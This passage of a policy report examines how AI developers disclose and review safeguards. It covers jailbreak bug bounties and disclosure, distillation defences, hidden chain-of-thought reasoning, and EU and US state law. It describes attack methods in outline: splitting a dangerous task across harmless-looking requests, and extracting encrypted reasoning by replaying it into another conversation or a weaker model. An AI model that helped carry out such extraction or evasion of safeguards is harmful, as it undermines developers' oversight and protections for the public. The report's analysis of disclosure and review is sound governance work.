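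Biologists waited longer for access to Mythos. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a new access programme. R&D World reported that the programme, developed with the US government, was open in September only to selected US organisations, by invitation. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through the programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

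OpenAI's life-science programme is also for institutions. Applicants need an existing service agreement and request a form through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use of the model, and continues to monitor them after granting access. These checks are sensible for a university or drug company, but they leave an independent researcher with little chance of qualifying.

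Anthropic also gives some customers access to a model's capability without giving them the unrestricted model. Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks fixes. The product limits what customers can do with the model, so Anthropic can rely less on knowing who they are.

An attacker can divide a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic monitors for patterns across requests. It keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, but some businesses insist on zero data retention.

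Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In November it was in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention before they adopt it. During that period, Anthropic is presumably less able to detect misuse spread across many conversations.

Users who think a classifier has flagged them by mistake have some less formal options. Anthropic invites feedback, and it told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Vetted access can also prevent future blocks, but vetting checks who a user is and what they work on, not whether the classifier was right, as an appeal would. A student with a harmless question may deserve to win an appeal but have no reason to seek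 access to Mythos.

### Reporting flaws

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

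These agreements can bind researchers long after a developer has fixed the problem. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A researcher who refuses these terms has no safe alternative, because posting a powerful jailbreak online would give it to attackers before anyone could fix it.

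Other developers offer less to researchers who want to report a jailbreak. Google directs people to feedback buttons and a legal complaint form, neither of which lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced dangerous chemical-weapons guidance, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may contribute to such silence, since a record of the report could help someone suing the company.

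Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting cyber flaws than biological ones, even though both involve serious harm to the public. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Submitters are not paid, but they can publish the jailbreak after coordinating the timing with Anthropic and can report it to other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government intervened over Fable 5. The timing supports them, but the nature of the harm may also matter. Software owners can fix many of the flaws attackers might exploit, but nobody can quickly protect a population against a new pathogen. That is a good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, but a much weaker reason to stop a researcher from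 ever saying that it existed.

They also complain that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by rules researchers cannot see. Developers like to advertise how well their safeguards resist attack, so they have a reason to give serious findings a low grade. Gleave says that even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that the companies dispute severity and decide alone when to fix a problem.

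Anthropic has begun to address this for cyber. Its draft severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been rated serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner can find it.

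Publishing the scale makes it easier to challenge a grade, though Anthropic still does the grading. The discovery score could encourage secrecy, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero on it. A zero is reasonable as an estimate of immediate risk, since attackers cannot use a technique they do not know. But it is a poor guide to how badly the safeguard failed, and someone else may soon find the same technique.

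Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should keep dangerous prompts and answers confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Developers should publish their grading rules and preferably allow appeals to an independent expert. They should also accept reports year-round and routinely share information about jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

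They propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would check who is submitting reports, grade the reports by common standards, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and give the developers a limited time to act. Researchers could then publish their work and receive a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

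The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, is the model for a clearinghouse that would handle reports about AI systems. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends such reports into the CERT process. Developers don't have to take part, so a company that ignores emailed reports could also ignore those from a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse that collected working biological jailbreaks would also need very strong security.

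The right disclosure deadline depends partly on how quickly developers can fix a jailbreak. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. If so, a deadline of a few months might expire while the model is still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Developers could help settle the disagreement by publishing how long their fixes take, without revealing how any jailbreak works.

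The proposed clearinghouse would handle only failures that let harmful requests through. A biologist with hundreds of examples of harmless questions that a classifier had blocked would still have to take them to the developer.

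## How are safeguards against copying and competition disclosed and reviewed today?

A customer wrongly flagged by a distillation defence is in much the same position as that biologist. Developers have published a good deal about these safeguards, including some kinds of figures they don't give for biology safeguards. But they mostly publish these figures to report an attack or announce a fix, and few outsiders have checked the results.

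### Contract terms, regional blocks and bans

The simplest commercial safeguard is a contract term that anyone can read, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models. The policy researcher Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all consider distillation by Chinese developers a breach of their terms, because it was done to train direct competitors.

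CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and other companies offer tools that let business customers distill custom versions of their models. Whether a developer objects to distillation therefore depends on whether it gave permission and whether the resulting model competes with its own products. A startup that wants to use Claude's answers to train a small model for sorting customer emails might reasonably be unsure whether that is allowed.

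Regional blocks are easier to understand because customers can see whom they exclude. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But this rule excludes Chinese hospitals as completely as Chinese AI developers.

Distillers get around the block through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

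Developers have responded by banning whole networks. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Bans on this scale make sense if attackers can replace single accounts easily, but they also cut off the reseller's other customers. Many of those customers were presumably evading the regional block, though that doesn't make them distillers. The totals don't show how many bans were mistakes.

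Customers usually notice a ban or a message from Fable 5's distillation classifier, but other defences could be harder to notice. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not say whether it would tell customers when it altered an output for this reason. If it didn't, a customer flagged by mistake might not find out, like the users subject to Fable 5's hidden restriction in June. The defences Anthropic announced in October are mainly blocks and technical restrictions, which are easier to notice.

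### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at their release in September 2024. According to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*, the company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". The chain of thought is the model's written reasoning, which developers can monitor for signs of bad behaviour. Hiding it is a mixed-purpose safeguard because OpenAI gave both a business reason and a safety reason.

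OpenAI now puts more emphasis on safety. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, mentions intellectual property briefly and concentrates on the danger that a copied model could help with cyberattacks the original would refuse. OpenAI has also tested whether cyberattack abilities pass to the copy. The change of emphasis may be sincere, since the models have become far more capable, but the safeguard still protects OpenAI's competitive advantage.

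OpenAI's early enforcement was clumsy. Some users who asked o1-preview about its reasoning received emails telling them to stop and follow the terms of use. One user said that using the words "reasoning trace" was enough to trigger a warning. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat after telling the model not to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. These messages were a kind of trigger notice, but they left users unsure what they had done wrong.

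A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, even when the developer does not want to store that reasoning or let the customer read it. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Attackers discovered that they could copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and get a model to write it out in plain text.

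OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to distill the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, with the heaviest traffic on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and said that people associated with Moonshot were at its core. It did not say how many requests succeeded.

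OpenAI has since explained its main fixes in some detail. GPT-6.2 ties its reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning. Anthropic made similar changes, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Some developers had to adapt their software, so the changes made extra work even for customers whom no classifier had flagged.

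### What the developers' figures measure

In its February figures, Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 13 million (about four-fifths) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic identified who was behind the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched some Moonshot activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

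Anthropic's evidence is fairly persuasive, especially the detail about MiniMax, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic did not release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how it decided which exchanges to count. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Other developers have reported similar campaigns, which makes the general claim more credible. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes one in which attackers sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning in languages other than English.

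The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the distillers gained. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A developer that lacks its own training methods for a particular skill can improve quickly by copying a leading model, but most distillation is more mundane, such as using a model to clean up existing data.

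In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had cut the amount of Claude's hidden reasoning that distillers extracted on Anthropic's own platform by around 90 to 99%. In its one-line description of the post, Anthropic claims more broadly that it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%. That doesn't follow from the figure, because distillers can also train a model on ordinary answers.

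The range is wide, since a 90% cut leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if distillers found a method that its systems missed, the measured amount would fall even if they were still getting just as much. KultureGeek points out that some distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

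Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which presumably means that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Even at such a low rate, most blocked requests could be legitimate if attacks are rare. For example, if a million requests included 100 attempts to extract reasoning, classifiers with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block about 1,000 legitimate requests, even if they caught all 100 attacks. These mistakes would probably most affect people with good reasons to ask about a model's reasoning, such as academics who study it.

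These mistakes can cost customers money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, if it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The charge is meant to make repeated attacks expensive, but it also means that whether a customer pays for a blocked request depends partly on Anthropic's estimate of its own accuracy. An independent check of that estimate would therefore be valuable even to customers with no interest in distillation.

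The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying the new system is "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". Readers have little to check that comparison against, because the August biology update did not include a figure for harmful requests caught.

OpenAI's November figures come from a controlled test rather than real traffic. Six attacker models tried to make the system reveal reasoning from an earlier request, adapting to its responses. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. In a second test, the attackers tried to extract reasoning from the current request, and the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

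In such a test, OpenAI knows when an attack has succeeded, so it doesn't have to guess how many it missed. But the attackers were automated, and a determined team of people might find attacks that they missed. The average could also hide a large difference between attackers. If all six counted equally, an average of 0.2% could mean that one succeeded 1.2% of the time and the other five never did. OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards between the two measurements, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

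Even so, a fall from 54.0% to 0.2% would greatly hinder a distiller. If all 16,000 requests in July had been attacks like those in the first test, about 8,640 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, so 32 successes would be of little use, but 32 successful requests for help with a biological weapon could be disastrous. A distillation defence can therefore be effective while letting through a share of attacks that would be unacceptable for a biology classifier.

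### Who checks these safeguards

Anthropic had internal and external teams try to get around its new distillation classifiers, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The external teams' work is a form of external review, but Anthropic measured the headline figures itself, as KultureGeek emphasises. OpenAI's test was also internal. There appears to be no published independent audit of either company's results.

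The most informative outside work is a paper by independent security researchers, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, which covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers took encrypted reasoning from each company's leading model and gave it to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. They ran the test in early July and reported it to the companies. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report.

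The paper is dated 10 August, about a month after the test. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses and linked to the paper in its post. Non-disclosure agreements can prevent such publication for biological jailbreaks, so hidden reasoning received more open scrutiny than a biology classifier usually does. This is probably partly because the weakness resembled an ordinary software flaw, which the companies could fix before anyone published the method.

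But the researchers tested only whether they could recover hidden reasoning, not distillation defences in general. They did not test how often classifiers flag legitimate customers or whether developers ban the right accounts, which is what an affected customer would most want to know.

Governments get their information about distillation mostly from the companies complaining about it. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee in February about Chinese developers' methods. A US government testing centre later assessed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as the most capable openly released model for cyberattacks at the time, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says that Zhipu built the model partly by extracting cyber abilities from US models. The centre's assessment supports the claim that the model is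 dangerous, but it didn't test Anthropic's safeguards.

It can also be hard to establish whether a rival copied a model. The US government accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model's abilities to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this in July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. OpenAI later gave an account of the July campaign, with more detail on attempts to extract reasoning than on what went into K3.

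Developers have another credibility problem because others accuse them of training on data without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but received no answer before publication. These accusations are a reason to be cautious about letting the same companies decide alone which kinds of copying are legitimate, though they don't weaken the technical evidence of distillation.

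The frontier-development restriction has received even less outside attention than the distillation defences. METR's work on Fable 5.2 tested the model's abilities rather than the restriction. There appears to be no public outside test of how accurately the visible restriction separates rivals from ordinary researchers.

There also seems to be no vetted-access programme that lifts these restrictions for AI researchers, comparable to Anthropic's programmes for some security and life-science professionals. OpenAI's distillation tools permit customers to make custom models in a way that would otherwise be a problem, but they don't help an academic who needs to read a model's full reasoning.

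Such a programme would be harder to design than one for biologists. A developer can check that a biologist works at a legitimate institution and does not intend to hurt anyone. An AI researcher could pass the same check and still work for a competitor, so the developer would also have to decide how much competition it was willing to help. Leaving that decision entirely to the company would be awkward, but no independent body appears to hear appeals from people flagged by a distillation defence or frontier-development restriction.

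### Sharing information with competitors

OpenAI shared its findings about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company also shares signs of such attacks with other model providers. The Forum's public paper explains the main methods of distillation and identifies the extraction of reasoning as one of the most urgent problems. But a developer needs more specific information to recognise a particular network of accounts.

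AI companies have good reason to share information about distillers, because the same distillers use several companies' models. Anthropic says that partners' observations helped it identify some of those behind the February campaigns. Without such sharing, a network banned by one company could continue unnoticed at another.

The companies sharing the information compete with one another, and often with the people they want to exclude. Agreements among rivals about whom to serve generally raise antitrust concerns. Warning another company about a set of fraudulent accounts is probably easy to defend, especially if each company then makes its own decision. An agreement to refuse service to a particular startup would be much harder to defend, as would using the exchange to discuss prices, product plans or what legitimate customers are building.

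Outsiders can't see what the companies share, so they can't tell how close it comes to that line. Legal uncertainty could also make companies too cautious to share useful warnings. For a customer, the main danger is that one company's mistake will spread to others. A legitimate business could lose access to several leading models without learning that their developers had all acted on the same information.

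### Current practice compared

The table mainly covers Anthropic's practice because all four safeguards appear in its models. "None known" means no public example has been found.

| | Biology classifier | Cyber classifier | Distillation defence | Frontier-development restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | In the launch post | In the launch post | In the launch post | Only in the system card in June; in the launch announcement for Fable 5.2 |
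| Coverage | Broad fields; detailed rules unpublished | Detailed list in four groups | Contract terms and general signs of a campaign | General description with examples |
| Trigger notice | Yes | Yes | Yes for Fable 5's classifier; unclear for altered outputs | None at first; visible after the reversal; none for limits set in training |
| Performance | About 85% fewer fallbacks after the August update | 407 of 410 attempts flagged in one test; 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 | 90 to 99% less reasoning extracted; under 0.1% false positives | Early estimate of 0.03% of traffic affected, later removed |
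| Inner workings | Outline | Outline | Outline, with some detail on how reasoning is protected | Methods listed in June; little detail since |
| Outside testing | Experts tested the model without safeguards; bug bounty under non-disclosure agreements | Paid attackers and government bodies | External teams; independent researchers on hidden reasoning | None known |
| Vetted access | Yes, for approved organisations | Yes, for approved organisations | None known for AI researchers | None known |
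| Independent appeal | None known | None known | None known | None known |

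## What does the law require for each kind of safeguard?

Developers chose most of the practices in that table themselves, but legislators have begun to require some of them. The new AI laws are about catastrophic harm, so they apply mainly to biology and cyber classifiers. A customer who objects to a distillation defence or a frontier-development restriction must rely mostly on general law about deception, contracts and competition, which courts have rarely applied to AI models.

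As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but developers don't have to follow the main rules in those laws yet.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

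The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted in 2025, supplies detail that Article 55 leaves out. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Other developers must demonstrate compliance another way.

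The Code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for systemic risks not on this list. The Code's examples of where to look include privacy, economic security and the concentration of power.

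The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the fullest account. The developer normally has to give it a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe every safety measure and its limitations, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The developer can remove material only if national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

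Signatories must test how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. The more their case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. Outside evaluators who are independent of the developer, including financially, must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or unless the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

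After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't block them from publishing for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The non-disclosure agreements in the biology bug bounties are far more restrictive. But the Code mentions bug bounties separately, as one possible way to monitor a model, so it is unclear whether their participants get the same protection as the evaluators.

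The evaluators must also be able to see the model's chain of thought, if it has one. OpenAI hides that reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons, but it must show it to these evaluators if it wants to follow the Code. A company can therefore keep a commercial safeguard in place for the public while lifting it for safety testing.

The Code does much less for users whom a safeguard flags by mistake. A recital encourages developers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but the Code doesn't require them to publish false-positive rates or tell users when a safeguard is triggered. One of its examples of a safety measure is training a model to "provide unhelpful responses" to certain requests. A developer could presumably do this without telling the user and still follow the Code.

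### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI legislation, 2025). Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law is built around "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

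- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved, though the developer doesn't have to involve any. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

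California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments Governor Hochul signed in March brought the act close to California's law. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a repeat violation can cost $3 million, and the framework must describe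 "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider requiring developers to publish more safety information, so New York's disclosure rules may expand without a new law.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template but adds a compulsory audit. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

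The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and must assess the developer's internal controls. This is different from testing a safeguard, because an auditor might confirm that a company ran every promised test of its biology classifier without finding out how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. A company that promises little in its framework will also find the audit easier to pass.

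California passed two related laws in September 2026. SB 813 covers outside organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. Neither appears to require developers to hire a verifier or auditor. Both will probably start in 2027, because most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, according to *SB 813* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker GovBuddy.

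SB 813 may cover commercial safeguards as well as those against catastrophic risk. In a committee analysis of an earlier version, the California State Assembly defined a "covered audit" to include any check on whether an AI system complies with applicable state law. If the final law kept that definition, a developer could ask a verifier to check a distillation defence against California's consumer-protection law. The developer would have little reason to do so unless customers demanded it.

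### Which safeguards do these definitions cover?

All of these laws cover the biology classifier, because it is meant to stop a model from giving the kind of expert help they describe, and the potential harm far exceeds their thresholds. The American definitions exclude information already publicly available in a similar form, so a textbook answer doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under them. A developer might still block that answer as part of a safety margin.

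US law only partly covers the cyber classifier. The state definitions include cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Read literally, they leave out a criminal who directs the attack himself and uses a model as an assistant, even if the attack does more than $1 billion in damage. They also leave out smaller attacks, such as ransomware that shuts down one company. The EU's definition applies regardless of human involvement and expressly includes making attacks easier for malicious people. Developers' published frameworks tend to cover both autonomous and human-directed attacks, and a developer has to keep the promises in its California framework, but the stricter duty would then come from what the developer chose to write.

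A defence against distillation will usually fall outside these requirements. When a rival copies a model, the developer bears the immediate loss, and the state laws expressly exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. The EU Code requires protection against theft, but its detailed measures cover a model's weights, not the answers that a distiller collects.

A developer could argue that its defence against copying reduces catastrophic risk, because a distilled copy without safeguards might help someone build a weapon. The argument has some force under the EU's broad definition. It is weaker under the state laws, because the catastrophic incident must involve a "frontier model", which takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Many distilled copies would fall below that threshold, since people use distillation partly to save computing power.

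Whether European rules cover the frontier-development restriction could depend on how the developer justifies it. The Code's description of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer that relies on the restriction to argue that such risks are acceptable must describe it to the AI Office and test it, but apparently has to do neither if it calls the restriction a way to protect its business. The state definitions are narrower and don't mention AI research, so state laws would probably cover the restriction only if the developer included it in its framework.

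The duties to assess, test and report on catastrophic risk therefore don't apply to a purely commercial safeguard, but a few of the disclosure duties in these laws apply whatever the safeguard is for.

California requires a transparency report to include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A ban on building competing models and a frontier-development restriction that applies to every customer both seem to qualify. But California accepts a report that is part of a longer document, such as a system card, so Anthropic's disclosure of its hidden restriction in June probably satisfied the rule even though most customers would never have read it.

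In the EU, the Model Report that developers send to the AI Office must list the topics on which they intend the model to refuse instructions, whatever the reason. A developer could argue that a safeguard that makes the model answer badly is not a refusal, and so leave out a safeguard that users can't see.

Business customers are entitled to more under Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". A deliberate weakness in some kinds of programming is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, whether the developer's motive is safety or profit. But the duty doesn't cover people who only use a chatbot, and the article doesn't specify how prominent the information must be. The Commission doesn't appear to have applied the duty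 to a hidden safeguard.

None of these laws requires developers to notify users when a safeguard is triggered. Even for the biology classifier, where the duties are heaviest, a developer could comply by informing the regulator and publishing a summary, without telling the affected user.

### What may developers keep secret?

California lets developers redact their published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York and Illinois allow redaction on the same grounds. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The training examples for a biology classifier could qualify for redaction on both commercial and safety grounds.

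A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers can at least see that something is missing. But a developer can often avoid redaction, because the framework only has to describe its approach and the transparency report only has to summarise the results. It doesn't have to justify leaving out details that the law never required it to publish.

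The EU Code lets developers remove material from their public summaries to keep safeguards effective and "to protect sensitive commercial information". That phrase seems broader than "trade secrets", and the Code doesn't require developers to explain each removal to the public. The AI Office still sees the removed material, and the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information.

In Illinois, the auditor sees the unredacted documents, but under the Senate's version the state receives a redacted audit report, and the same limits apply when an official asks for access. The public also gets a redacted copy and a summary. If the auditor misses a problem that only appears in the redacted material, the state may be unable to find it. The EU's regulator is in a stronger position, but it needs enough staff to read what it receives.

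Developers' incident reports and their assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public-records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Journalists therefore can't obtain these documents through a public-records request, even when they concern a serious failure.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or divulge "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". They also said they should give trusted bodies, including their home governments, the details they withhold from the public.

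The Seoul wording requires companies to weigh commercial sensitivity against public benefit. If publishing how often a biology classifier fails would slightly embarrass a company but greatly help the public judge whether the model is safe, the company should publish the figure, even if it is commercially sensitive. California's rule lets a company redact a real trade secret however much the public would gain from seeing it, as long as the redaction is necessary to protect the secret. But the Seoul commitments are voluntary, the companies do the weighing themselves, and no regulator can penalise them for getting it wrong. The commitments also cover only severe risks, so they provide no basis for demanding details of a distillation defence that protects revenue.

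### What does general law add?

Laws on deception apply to the sale of almost anything, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. A company that complies with every AI statute can therefore still break the law by misleading its customers. The example below sets out the legal tests. Three other areas of general law may limit what a developer can do with a commercial safeguard.

Developers can usually enforce their contract terms by closing accounts, but it is harder for a customer to complain about weak answers, because the terms commonly offer the service "as is", without promising that any answer will be good. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, which could help a customer who paid for a model that the seller had secretly made worse, though courts don't appear to have ruled on such a case. Courts generally won't use that duty to override what the contract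 expressly allows.

European consumers have better protection. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content requires a digital service to perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account the seller's public statements. A seller that wants to provide less has to tell the consumer specifically what falls short before the sale, and the consumer has to accept it expressly and separately. A passage in a long system card would not meet that standard. It is unclear what a consumer can reasonably expect from a language model, since it makes mistakes on difficult tasks even without a safeguard. The directive doesn't protect businesses.

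**Competition.** American companies can generally choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, but the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the dominant ski operator in Aspen ended a profitable joint ticket with its only competitor. The case would be somewhat similar if a developer had sold a rival full access for years, then gave up that revenue to hurt the rival. But several companies sell leading models, so the rival would struggle to prove monopoly power. Its case would be weaker still if the developer's terms had forbidden competing uses from the start.

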